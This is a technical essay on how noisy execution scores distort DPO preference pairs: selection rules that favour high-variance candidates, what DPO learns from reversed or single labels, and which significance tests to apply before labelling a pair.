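In a hypothetical pool, four *steady* candidates always score 0.6, and four *gambles* score 0 or 1 with equal probability. The steady candidates are better, with an expected score of 0.6 against 0.5. The developer runs each candidate once and pairs the highest scorer with the lowest.

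The four gambles have 16 equally likely combinations of results:

- In 14 of them, at least one gamble scores 1 and at least one scores 0. The top and bottom scorers are both gambles, so the pair compares equals.
- In one, all four gambles score 1. The pair has a gamble as chosen and a steady candidate as rejected, which is the wrong way round.
- In one, all four score 0. The pair has a steady candidate as chosen and a gamble as rejected, which is correct.

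87.5% of the pairs compare equally good candidates, and the other 12.5% put the better candidate first half the time. The developer could collect a million of these pairs without learning that the steady candidates are better.

A small change makes the labels misleading. If each gamble succeeds 55% of the time, its expected score is 0.55, still below 0.6. But all four gambles succeed in 9.2% of pools and all four fail in only 4.1%, so reversed pairs outnumber correct ones by more than two to one. Comparing one steady candidate with one gamble has the same flaw, because the gamble wins 55% of the time. A single run favors the candidate that is more likely to win the comparison, which isn't always the one with the higher average. Running each candidate more often will correct this, unlike collecting more prompts, because the average scores approach the expected scores.

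This reversal can happen with graded scores and runtimes, where a candidate with a worse average can still win often. On pass-or-fail tasks, the candidate with the higher pass rate is always more likely to win.

#### Pairing the winner with a random candidate

Some developers label the highest-scoring candidate as chosen and a random one of the others as rejected. Pace and colleagues did this with UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four rated responses each.

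In the original pool, where each gamble succeeds half the time, this rule strongly favours the gambles. In 15 pools out of 16, at least one gamble scores 1, and a gamble is then the chosen candidate. Four of the seven remaining candidates are steady, so the probability that a gamble is chosen over a steady candidate is 15/16 × 4/7, or about 54%. A steady candidate is correctly chosen over a gamble only when all four gambles fail, so the probability of such a pair is 1/16 × 4/7, or about 4%. Among the pairs that compare the two types, 15 in 16 therefore rank the worse type first.

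When the rejected candidate is chosen at random, successful gambles nearly always enter the training set, but most failed ones never do. The highest-versus-lowest rule avoided this imbalance because failed gambles became the rejected candidates.

Repeated runs help, but it takes many of them. At least one of the four gambles still averages above 0.6 in 56% of pools with five runs each, 43% with twenty, and 7% with a hundred. The top scorer is the luckiest of the four, so its average takes more runs to come down than the average of a gamble chosen in advance.

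For an agent, the steady candidate might be a small repair that reliably meets 60% of a task's requirements, and the gamble might be a complete rewrite that meets all or none of them. Pairs built with this rule would teach the agent to prefer the rewrite. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, not a measured result, but experiments with related methods suggest the same effect.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied models that learn to act by imitating attempts with a high reward. In their simplest example, one action always earns 1, and another is a gamble that earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. A third of the attempts that earned 1 used this gamble, so a model that imitates those attempts will gamble a third of the time and average −0.17, however much data it has. To fix this, they grouped attempts by shared behaviour and labelled each with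 its group's average reward. Averaging several runs of one candidate also reduces the effect of luck.

Osband (2026), in *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, found a similar weakness in a reinforcement learning method that concentrates on surprising successes. When he added noise to the rewards for every action, the performance of both this method and the standard one declined gradually. When he added noise to the rewards for only one action, the new method did better than the standard one at low noise but collapsed at high noise. Osband also proved that nothing computed from a single reward and the model's own probabilities can distinguish a real breakthrough from a lucky draw.

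Neither experiment used DPO, which also learns from rejected outputs. The experiments support the narrower point that selecting successes favours risky behaviour when some options are noisier than others.

Developers sometimes want a preference for gambles. If users will run an agent four times and can recognise the best result, a gamble with a 50% success rate gives them a perfect score 94% of the time, while the steady candidate never scores above 0.6. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces failures of the kind Paster and colleagues described to a mismatch between what counts as success in the training data and what the developer ultimately measures. It finds that imitating successes is a cautious way to improve a model when the two match. The score used to build pairs should therefore reflect how people will use the agent.

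### What happens when the pool grows

Generating more candidates makes it more likely that a worse one comes first by luck. Osband describes a slot machine that pays $50 once in a hundred plays, for an average of $0.50, and an alternative that always pays $1. If half the candidates in a pool behave like the slot machine and half like the alternative, and each is run once, a slot machine comes first in 4% of pools of eight and 28% of pools of 64.

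How much this matters depends on how often extreme luck occurs. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, each with high or low skill plus some luck, and repeatedly replaced the worst-performing tenth. When luck followed a normal distribution, the share of highly skilled firms kept rising. When luck had a long tail, making extreme values more common, and each firm kept its initial draw, the share rose, then fell back to nearly 50%, where it had started. The firms that survived longest were mostly the extraordinarily lucky ones. When every firm drew fresh luck in each round, selection worked again, even with the long tail.

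A stored score keeps the random error from its original run, while re-running the candidate produces a new error. A developer who generates 200 candidates and ranks them on one run each therefore has a less reliable ranking than one who re-runs the leading candidates before forming a pair. For runtimes, the problem is worse at the bottom of the ranking. Interruptions only make programs slower, so the slowest program in a large pool may be an ordinary one that the operating system interrupted.

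In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled up to hundreds of responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and used DPO to train models on the highest and lowest scorers. The trained models got worse as the number of samples increased.

To find a better rule, Xiao and colleagues treated the rewards for each prompt as roughly normally distributed and marked seven positions: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. These give 21 possible pairs. They trained with all 21 and evaluated four models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. The position of the rejected response mattered a great deal, and taking it from two standard deviations below the mean worked better than taking the minimum.

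They then proposed a rule that works for pools of any size, which is to choose the best of all the responses and reject the worst of only five. In a normal distribution, the worst of five lies about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean on average, while the worst of 200 lies about 2.7 below. As the pool grows, the chosen response can therefore improve without the rejected one becoming more extreme.

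Only part of this result carries over to noisy runs. The reward model's errors are systematic, so repeated scoring would not average them out, and the standard deviation in the study measures differences between responses, not execution noise. The experiment also does not show that wrong labels caused the decline. The lowest-scoring responses may have been so bad that the model had little to learn from rejecting them.

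The warning that a rule which works with five samples can fail with 200 still applies here, but the recommended position of two standard deviations below the mean is harder to apply. In the pool of steady candidates and gambles, scores have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.36, so that position would be a score of −0.16, which no candidate can get.

Researchers also disagree about how much the rejected response matters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that the quality of the rejected one may have a fairly limited effect. Both findings could be true, because a rejected response could matter little over most of the range and still do harm at the extreme. If the chosen response does matter more, choosing a weak response after a lucky run will usually do more harm than rejecting a good one after an unlucky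 run.

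## What does DPO learn from pairs that are partly luck?

DPO can still learn the right preferences when some labels are wrong, because the Bradley–Terry model behind its loss assumes that the better output wins more often, but not always. If A is better than B and wins 70% of their comparisons, the 30% of labels that favor B are consistent with the model. For some kinds of noise, the labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and DPO would then learn the right order from enough data, however noisy the runs.

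### Noise that fits the loss exactly

Suppose each run's score is the candidate's expected score μ plus noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The noise has scale τ and a standard deviation of about 1.28τ. If we leave out a constant that is the same for both candidates, the probability that a run of A scores below *t* is exp(−*a* e^(−*t*/τ)), where *a* = e^(μ_A/τ). The formula for B is the same, with *b* = e^(μ_B/τ) in place of *a*.

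A wins if B scores below whatever A happens to score. Multiplying A's density at *t* by the probability that B falls below *t*, integrating over all *t*, and substituting *u* = e^(−*t*/τ) gives

$$
P(S_A > S_B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{a}{\tau}\, e^{-t/\tau}\, e^{-(a+b)e^{-t/\tau}}\, dt = \int_0^\infty a\, e^{-(a+b)u}\, du = \frac{a}{a+b} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\tau}\right),
$$

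where *S* is the score from one run and σ is again the logistic function, not a standard deviation. This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward μ/τ. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use the case τ = 1. Normal noise of equal size on every candidate gives nearly the same curve.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, apart from constants, the Bradley–Terry loss on such labels is the average KL divergence between the true probability that one output wins and the probability the model predicts. That divergence is zero only when the two probabilities agree, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, DPO learns the margin (μ_A − μ_B)/τ, the true gap divided by the noise scale.

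The margin stops growing when the gradient contributions from correct and reversed labels cancel. In the running example, A wins 70% of the single-run comparisons that have a winner, so the margin settles at log(7/3), or about 0.85. At that point each correct label has weight 0.3 in the gradient and each reversed one has weight 0.7, which balances out because there are seven correct labels for every three reversed ones.

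*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version. A small gradient step raises an output's probability if its win rate in the data is higher than the current model implies, and lowers it if the win rate is lower. The proof treats each output separately, although similar outputs share parameters.

Pass-or-fail runs also fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly if the developer discards ties. The reward is then log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is a candidate's pass rate, so DPO ranks candidates by pass rate. Pukdee and colleagues cover this case with a more general result, that Bradley–Terry holds whenever the chosen and rejected outputs for a prompt are independent draws from two distributions. A developer can meet this condition by pairing a random program that passed with a random one that failed.

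### Why more runs push the model further

Combining the learned margin with the definition of DPO's reward in *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the probabilities of the trained model:

$$
\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\beta\tau}\right).
$$

The noise scale and β appear only as a product, so noisier runs have the same effect as a larger β and keep the model closer to the reference model. Averaging four runs halves the noise and roughly doubles the learned gap, as halving β would. (The match is only rough because an average of Gumbel variables is not itself Gumbel.)

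If A passes 70% of the time and B passes 50%, running each ten times instead of once raises the margin from 0.85 to about 1.83. With β at 0.1, DPO would eventually multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by 4,800 with single runs and by 86 million with ten. Real training stops long before the ratio changes that much, but using ten runs still shifts it further toward A.

At a fixed β, training on averages instead of single runs gives the model more accurate labels and pushes it more strongly away from the reference model. If it does worse than the model trained on single runs, it may have moved too far, so a fair comparison requires tuning β separately for each dataset.

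### Labels reversed at a constant rate

A simpler picture of noise is that every label has the same probability η of being reversed, however far apart the candidates are. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, work out what DPO learns in this case with unlimited data. If *P* is the true probability that one output beats the other, the model learns

$$
P_{\text{noisy}} = P + (1-2P)\,\eta, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad P_{\text{noisy}} - \tfrac12 = (1-2\eta)\left(P-\tfrac12\right).
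$$

Reversed labels shrink every learned preference towards one half by the same factor. With 20% of labels reversed, a preference of 90% becomes 74% and one of 60% becomes 56%. The order of the outputs stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. Liang and colleagues present the theorem as proof that DPO does not tolerate noise, since the learned probabilities are wrong. But the theorem is fairly reassuring if the developer mainly cares which output the model prefers.

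Execution noise seldom flips preferences at a uniform rate, because the rate depends on how far apart the candidates are in quality. But if the noise is the same for every candidate, the better one still wins more than half the time.

With limited data, labels on different prompts can sometimes correct each other. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study a model partway through training, while its loss is still fairly near its starting value. They analyse uniform flips and also labels drawn with probability σ(reward gap/ω), which has the same form as the Gumbel result with ω as the noise scale. In their setting the prompts form two clusters inside the model, and the same answer is correct throughout each cluster. If the clusters are far enough apart, the error on new prompts stays near zero up to a flip rate of

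$$
\frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),
$$

where *N* is the number of labels and γ measures how tight the clusters are. More data therefore raises the tolerable flip rate towards one half. At exactly one half, the expected error is 50%.

This works because thousands of noisy labels bear on the same question, so the correct ones can outweigh the wrong ones. Im and Li checked the assumption on statements about a model's personality and goals, where the statements' internal representations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the centres of their groups. Programming problems share some lessons, such as using a set to remove duplicates, and labels from many problems can be combined to learn those. They can't be combined to determine whether one particular workflow beats another that differs only in a detail of its prompt.

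### One label for each pair

Most preference datasets label each pair only once, so no pair in them has the 7-to-3 mix of correct and reversed labels. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers an output whose true win rate against another is 80% but which wins all of their few comparisons in the dataset. The observed win rate is therefore 100%, which Bradley–Terry can match only with an infinite reward gap. The policy that best fits the data then gives the losing output zero probability, whatever the value of β.

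In the running example, a single decisive comparison of A and B has a 30% chance of favouring B. If the only label favours B, nothing in the data stops DPO from pushing the probability of A toward zero.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to a whole dataset in which no output appears in more than one pair. The highest-versus-lowest rule produces this kind of data, since each prompt contributes a single pair. If each output has its own parameter, the loss reaches its minimum only as the margin of every pair goes to infinity. A larger β slows this growth but does not change the limit. Some of these solutions give almost no probability to the chosen outputs and nearly all of it to outputs that are not in the data.

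Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also ran a tiny experiment with three possible outputs, comparing each pair once. One output won both of its comparisons, and after 18,000 training steps DPO had given it nearly all the probability at every β they tried. If the data had included one more comparison, which that output lost, the loss would have limited how far DPO raised its probability.

Developers usually stop training real language models early, and a model can't fit each pair separately because its outputs share parameters. What it learns from one pair also affects other outputs. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, the chosen output became more probable, and so did another output with a similar meaning. Correct labels can therefore outweigh a lucky one, but a single lucky win can also make many similar, mediocre candidates more probable.

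A wrong label gets the most weight in the gradient when the model has already learned the right order. Suppose other pairs have taught the model a margin of 2 in the correct direction. On a new pair of this kind, a correct label has weight 0.12 and a reversed label has weight 0.88, about seven times as much. Liang and colleagues warn that this weighting can amplify noise. If correct and reversed labels keep appearing in their true proportions, the same weighting makes the margin settle at the right value. It does harm when the reversed label is the only one and training repeats it on every pass through the data.

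Before DPO, the separate reward model gave some protection against overfitting. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on yes-or-no labels usually underfits them, so its rewards stay finite and the penalty for moving away from the reference model remains effective. They propose replacing DPO's loss with one that gives each pair a finite target margin.

### Filtering makes labels more certain, and more extreme

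Keeping only pairs whose order is nearly certain removes most of the reversed labels, but DPO still pushes the policy towards extremes because a near-certain preference implies a large reward gap. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds of winning, so raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% widens the gap by 2.3, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

Because the scores do not enter the DPO loss, yes-or-no labels carry information about the size of a difference only when they are noisy. If a developer can time two programs precisely enough to be sure that one is 1% faster, that program wins every comparison, just as a program ten times as fast would. With noisier timings and many repeated comparisons, the 1% pair would produce a mixture of labels, from which DPO would learn that the gap is small.

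Developers who build pairs from execution still have the scores and can use them to restore this information. Amini and colleagues change the DPO loss so that a pair with a wider score gap must reach a larger margin. They mention execution scores for code as one possible source of these scores.

In theory, a developer who filters strictly should watch how far the model moves from the reference model and be ready to stop training earlier. None of these papers tested that advice on filtered execution pairs.

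### Chance of winning and expected score

When some candidates are noisier than others, the worse candidate can win more often, as in the pool of steady candidates and gambles. To see what DPO learns from such labels, suppose candidate S always scores 0.6, while candidate G scores 0.7 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. G wins 60% of single-run comparisons, but its expected score is 0.42, lower than S's 0.6.

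With unlimited data, DPO learns a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of G. If β is 0.1, this multiplies the ratio of G's probability to S's by about 58. If the reference model produced the two equally often, the trained model would produce G 98% of the time, and the average score would fall from 0.51 to 0.42.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what Bradley–Terry training learns when comparisons depend on *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a comparison but that the learner cannot see. Its main examples are differences between human raters, but the luck of a run also fits the definition. The paper proves that, if the data compare all pairs of options equally often, the learned rewards rank the options by their average probability of beating the others. Voting theorists call this rule the *Borda count*.

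The ranking agrees with expected scores if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, apart from some unusual distributions. Otherwise it can go wrong even when the better candidate wins most of its comparisons. Consider three candidates:

- X scores 1 on 51% of runs and 0 on the rest, so its expected score is 0.51.
- Y always scores 0.4.
- Z always scores 0.3.

X has the highest expected score and beats Y and Z 51% of the time each. Y beats Z every time and X 49% of the time, so its average probability of winning is 74.5%, compared with 51% for X. DPO therefore ranks Y above X. The rewards that best fit the data predict that Y beats X in 67% of comparisons, but the true figure is 49%. If Z were not in the pool, DPO would rank X first, so the order of two candidates can depend on which others the developer sampled.

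Unlike G, which benefited from winning often by a little, X is at a disadvantage because it wins only about half the time, even though it wins by a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues saw this second effect in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was always worth its own number, while each option from 0.8 upwards was equally likely to be worth double its number or nothing. Every option's expected value was therefore its number, but the learned values closely followed the Borda count instead, which ranks a risky option worth 0.9 on average level with a safe one worth 0.4.

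#### What theory guarantees about accuracy

Wills and colleagues prove guarantees for *contextual preference accuracy*. This is the share of comparisons in which training has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with half credit if the ratio has not changed. If a predictor could assign any value to any pair, minimising the DPO loss would also maximise this accuracy. They also show that

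$$
\text{best possible accuracy} - \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}},
$$

where the excess loss is the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. An excess of 0.01 allows a shortfall of up to 14 percentage points, and an excess of 0.0001 allows 1.4.

Accuracy here means agreeing with whichever candidate wins more often. A model that prefers G to S is therefore as accurate as possible on that pair, even though G's expected score is lower. A model with perfect accuracy can still produce the worse output more often if the reference model strongly favoured that output.

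DPO cannot set each pair's margin independently, because each margin is the difference between two outputs' rewards. For any three outputs A, B and C, the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. Execution noise can produce preferences whose log-odds do not. Suppose one workflow scores 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability, a second scores 0.1, 0.6 or 0.8, and a third scores 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The first beats the second in five comparisons out of nine, the second beats the third equally often, and the third beats the first equally often. The log-odds of each win are 0.22, so the three add up to 0.67.

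No set of rewards can reproduce such a cycle. DPO's best fit gives all three workflows equal rewards and gets 50% accuracy, although 56% is possible. The lower accuracy does no harm here, since each workflow averages 0.5.

Wills and colleagues measure such violations by squaring the total around each triangle and averaging over random triples of outputs. If the average is not zero and no win probability is too close to 0 or 1, the excess loss has a floor that a larger network cannot remove. Their bound for limited data adds a term that depends on the number of pairs, but more pairs do not remove the floor. These approximation results assume that no preference is certain, so they do not cover pairs that always come out the same way.

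#### Averaging before comparing

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of expected scores from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. This limit applies to anyone who has only human preferences, but a developer who runs programs has the scores themselves and can average each candidate's scores before deciding which one won.

Running S and G twice each is enough to reverse what DPO learns. G's average exceeds 0.6 only if both of its runs succeed, which happens 36% of the time, so S now wins 64% of comparisons. With five runs each, S wins 92%.

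## How is a significance test applied to a pair of candidates?

Averaging several runs makes the better candidate more likely to come out ahead. But one candidate will usually come out ahead even when the two are equally good, and the averages alone don't show whether one is really better. A significance test lets the developer leave the pair undecided.

### The procedure

1. Before running anything, choose the number of runs per candidate, the test, the threshold for its p-value (usually 0.05), and the smallest difference in expected score that would be worth teaching the model.
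2. Run both candidates that many times under the same conditions.
3. Compute the gap between their scores and the p-value.
4. If the p-value is at or below the threshold and the gap is at least the smallest difference that matters, label the higher-scoring candidate as chosen and the other as rejected.
5. Otherwise, record the pair as undecided and keep the scores.

The choices in step 1 have to come first because the p-value is only valid if the plan doesn't depend on the results. A developer who keeps adding runs until the p-value drops below 0.05 will reach that threshold by luck too often. Similarly, a developer who picks the top and bottom scorers out of eight needs fresh runs to test them, since the first runs probably overstate the difference between them.

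The test should normally be two-sided, counting large gaps in either direction, because either candidate could end up chosen. Running a one-sided test in favour of the leader after looking at the scores doubles the real false-positive rate.

The candidates in an undecided pair are not necessarily equal. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a non-significant result with a wide range of uncertainty may only mean that there were too few runs.

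The right test depends on the type of score and on whether the two candidates faced the same inputs:

| Data | Test | What a small p-value is evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, separate runs | Fisher's exact test | Equal pass rates |
| Graded scores or runtimes, separate runs | Welch's t-test | Equal averages |
| The same, when only the order of scores matters | Mann–Whitney U test | Equal chances of winning a single comparison |
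| The same, with few runs | Permutation test | Identical distributions of scores |
| The same, with many runs and skewed scores | Bootstrap interval | Equal averages |
| Pass or fail on the same inputs | McNemar's test | Equal chances of being the only one to pass |
| Graded scores on the same inputs | Paired t-test | An average difference of zero |
| The same, when differences are far from normal | Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Differences symmetric around zero |

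### Pass-or-fail runs

Suppose candidates A and B from the running example get ten runs each. A passes seven and B passes five, matching their true pass rates. Fisher's exact test starts from the total of 12 passes and counts the ways to spread them over the 20 runs. There are 125,970 ways, all equally likely if A and B have the same pass rate. In 35% of them, each candidate gets six passes. Every other split is at least as uneven as seven to five, so the p-value is 0.65.

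Confidence intervals show that ten runs give only a rough estimate of a candidate's pass rate. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Wilson intervals, which work well for small counts. The 95% Wilson interval is 40% to 89% for seven passes out of ten, and 24% to 76% for five out of ten.

With ten runs per candidate, a result reaches the 0.05 threshold only if it is at least as uneven as nine passes to three, or eight to two. A and B produce such a result in A's favour about 5% of the time, and in B's favour about 0.03% of the time. Without a test, ten runs per candidate gave a correct label for 76% of pairs like this and a reversed one for 12%. The test removes nearly all the reversed labels but also loses more than nine in ten of the correct ones.

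More runs recover them. With a two-sided threshold of 0.05 and a power of 80%, the number of runs per candidate is approximately

$$
n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A-p_B)^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{0.46}{0.04} \approx 90 .
$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. Fisher's test is slightly conservative, so it needs about 100 runs per candidate. The same formula gives about 46 runs per candidate for pass rates of 95% and 75%, and nearly 1,400 for 70% and 65%.

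Ninety runs are far more than the developer needs just to rank A above B. With that many, B would come out ahead only about 0.2% of the time, whether or not the developer applies a test. But the developer doesn't know the gap in advance, and needs the extra runs to distinguish pairs like A and B from pairs with no difference, in which one candidate leads by luck.

For graded scores whose noise has standard deviation σ, the corresponding formula is *n* ≈ 15.7(σ/Δ)², where Δ is the true lead. Detecting a lead of half a standard deviation with 80% power takes about 63 runs per candidate, whereas ranking the better candidate first 95% of the time takes 22.

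### The smallest p-value a few runs can give

Many pipelines run each candidate only three or four times, which is too little data for some tests to return a significant result. A permutation test shows why. The developer pools the scores of both candidates, reassigns them to "A" and "B" in every possible way, and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. If the candidates are equal, every assignment is equally likely. A few runs allow only a few assignments, so the real one alone can be too large a share of them for the result to be significant.

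Three runs per candidate give six scores, which can be assigned to A and B in 20 ways. Even if all three of A's scores beat all three of B's, two of the 20 assignments have a gap that large, the real one and the one that swaps A's scores with B's. The two-sided p-value therefore can't go below 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs each, there are 70 assignments and the minimum is 2/70, or 0.029. With five, it is 0.008. *ScoreFlow* evaluates each workflow three times, which is too few to label any pair with this test at the 0.05 threshold.

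Fisher's test has the same lower limits. With four runs per candidate, the result is significant only if one candidate passes all four and the other fails all four. A and B produce that result in A's favour 1.5% of the time.

A t-test has no such minimum p-value. If A scores 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63 and B scores 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.0002, while the permutation test gives 0.10. The t-test's p-value is so much smaller because the test assumes the noise is normal and estimates its size from only three scores per candidate. When those scores are close together, the estimated noise is small and a gap of 0.11 is very large by comparison. That may be reasonable for timings on a quiet machine, but it can be badly wrong for an agent. A workflow that scores 1 on 90% of its runs and 0 on the rest has a 73% chance of scoring 1 on all three runs, in which case its estimated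 noise is zero.

Software that approximates p-values can report one lower than an exact test allows. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports a p-value of 0.043 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on five paired results. Five pairs have only 32 possible patterns of signs, so the smallest p-value an exact two-sided test can give is 2/32, or 0.0625. The reported figure matches the test's normal approximation, which is unreliable for so few pairs. A developer who labels thousands of pairs from small samples should check that the software computes exact p-values.

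### Graded scores and runtimes

Welch's t-test compares the averages of two sets of runs:

$$
t = \frac{\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B}{\sqrt{v_A/n_A + v_B/n_B}},
$$

where *s̄* is a candidate's average score, *v* the variance of its scores and *n* its number of runs. The denominator is the *standard error* of the gap, which measures how much the gap would vary if the developer repeated the whole experiment. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) used this test to compare learning methods with ten independent runs of each.

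Unlike the older form of the t-test, Welch's t-test doesn't assume that both candidates are equally noisy. That makes it suitable for comparing a candidate that always scores 0.6 with one that scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the noise comes from the second candidate, which must be run about 200 times to detect the difference of 0.1 in their mean scores with 80% power.

The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the scores. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), a robotics paper, explains it as a comparison of every trial of one method with every trial of another. The experiment had 30 trials of each of two methods on each of two tasks, which gives 900 pairs per task. The test statistic is the number of pairs in which the first method wins, with ties counted as half. Dividing it by 900 gives the probability that a random trial of the first method beats a random trial of the second.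 The paper used this test because the number of attempts per trial was capped, which distorts an average but does not change the ranks. Runtimes with a time limit have the same problem.

The choice of test can reverse the label, however, because the candidate that wins more often can have the lower expected score, as candidate G did against candidate S. Suppose each gets 100 runs. S always scores 0.6, and G scores 0.7 on exactly 60 runs and 0 on the other 40. The Mann–Whitney test, which compares how often each candidate beats the other, favours G with a p-value of about 0.008. Welch's test, which compares average scores, favours S with a p-value of about one in a million. Requiring significance doesn't prevent this disagreement, and more runs only strengthen both results. If the developer wants the higher expected score, the test has to compare averages.

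*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) advises against the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for a similar reason. It tests for any difference between two distributions, so with enough runs it would separate a candidate with consistent results from one with variable results, even if their averages were the same.

A permutation test can use the gap between the candidates' average scores as its test statistic, which makes it suitable for short, irregular sets of scores. The bootstrap also avoids assuming normal noise. The developer randomly resamples each candidate's scores with replacement and computes the gap each time. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form an interval, and the pair passes if that interval excludes zero.

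The bootstrap works with skewed scores but is unreliable with very small samples. If all three of A's scores are higher than all three of B's, every resampled average of A will be higher than every resampled average of B, so the interval always excludes zero. When two candidates have the same continuous score distribution, either one will outscore the other this way 10% of the time, so a nominal 5% error rate is actually at least 10%. With three or four runs, the permutation test is safer.

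### When both candidates face the same inputs

Some candidates handle many inputs. Two programs may run on the same test files, or two workflows may answer the same questions. Some inputs are harder than others for both, and a comparison input by input removes that shared variation. (Giving both candidates the same random conditions can have a similar effect.)

For graded scores, the developer takes the difference *D*ᵢ between the two scores on each input *i* and tests whether the differences average zero. The paired t-test divides their average by its standard error. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) chose this test because the two values it compared came from the same test item. It notes that the average must be roughly normally distributed, which people often assume when there are more than 30 items. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by absolute size and compares the ranks of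 the positive and negative ones, so a single huge difference can't dominate the result.

McNemar's test is the version for pass-or-fail outcomes. Suppose two workflows each answer the same 200 questions. Both succeed on 119 and both fail on 51, so these 170 questions provide no evidence about which is better. Of the other 30, the first workflow alone succeeds on 21 and the second alone on 9. If the workflows were equally good, each of these 30 questions would be equally likely to favor either one. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 9, in either direction, would then be about 0.04, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Fisher's test would compare only the totals, 140 successes against 128, and give a p-value of about 0.24.

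McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the two candidates' results differ, and there may be few of them. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), graders accepted 21.4% of one agent's reports and 9.5% of each of the other two agents' reports. But McNemar's test showed no significant difference between any two agents on the 70 prompts for which all three had grades.

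*METACURATE* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to decide whether to replace one data filter with another. Each filter ranked recorded attempts by coding agents, and a language model judged which attempt in a pair would make the better training example. There had to be at least five pairs that only one of the two filters ranked correctly, and the new filter had to be the correct one in a clear majority of them. It then had to do better again with fresh scores. The 5,674 judged pairs came from only 220 attempts, so they were far from independent, and the paper says that its nominal threshold doesn't guarantee an error rate. The same problem affects preference pairs that share a candidate.

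#### What counts as one observation

If a developer runs two workflows five times on each of 20 questions, each workflow has 100 scores. Whether these count as 100 observations or 20 depends on the claim the label is meant to support.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) shows that the choice of unit can change whether a difference is significant. Its test computes one difference per unit, flips the signs of the differences at random 100,000 times, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed one. The paper first averaged over repeated draws to get one difference per question, which tests whether a result would hold for other questions. It also averaged over questions to get one difference per draw, which tests whether the result would recur on the same questions. In one comparison with a simpler method, the differences were significant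 across draws but not across questions.

Timing two programs 50 times each on one input can show which is faster on that input, but not on others. If the goal is to teach a model to write programs that are generally faster, the input should be the unit of analysis. The developer first averages each program's repeated timings on each input, then applies the test to the differences between the two programs, with one difference per input.

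A test can also use the wrong unit by covering the whole dataset instead of a single pair. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) ran a Wilcoxon test on measured characteristics of the chosen and rejected answers in a DPO dataset and found significant differences. That is a sensible way to describe a dataset, but it doesn't show whether any single pair is labeled correctly. If 4,000 of 10,000 independent labels were reversed, a test on the whole set would still give overwhelming evidence that chosen candidates tend to be better.

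### Why the gap needs a minimum size

With enough runs, almost any difference becomes significant. Two programs that average 100 and 101 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, are hard to tell apart after 50 timings each. After 400 timings each, the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.005. The first program is then very probably faster, but only by 1%, and the DPO loss does not depend on the size of the gap.

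*g-DPO* (2025), which trains models of proteins, compared the predicted properties of sequences from two models. On one dataset the difference was significant at the 0.01 level, but the two cumulative distributions were never more than 0.029 apart, and the paper treats them as practically identical.

The developer has to decide the smallest difference worth teaching the model, for instance a 10% speedup or a 10-point increase in pass rate. Requiring this minimum also guards against small biases that repeated runs don't remove, such as one program always running second, when the machine has already loaded the data it needs.

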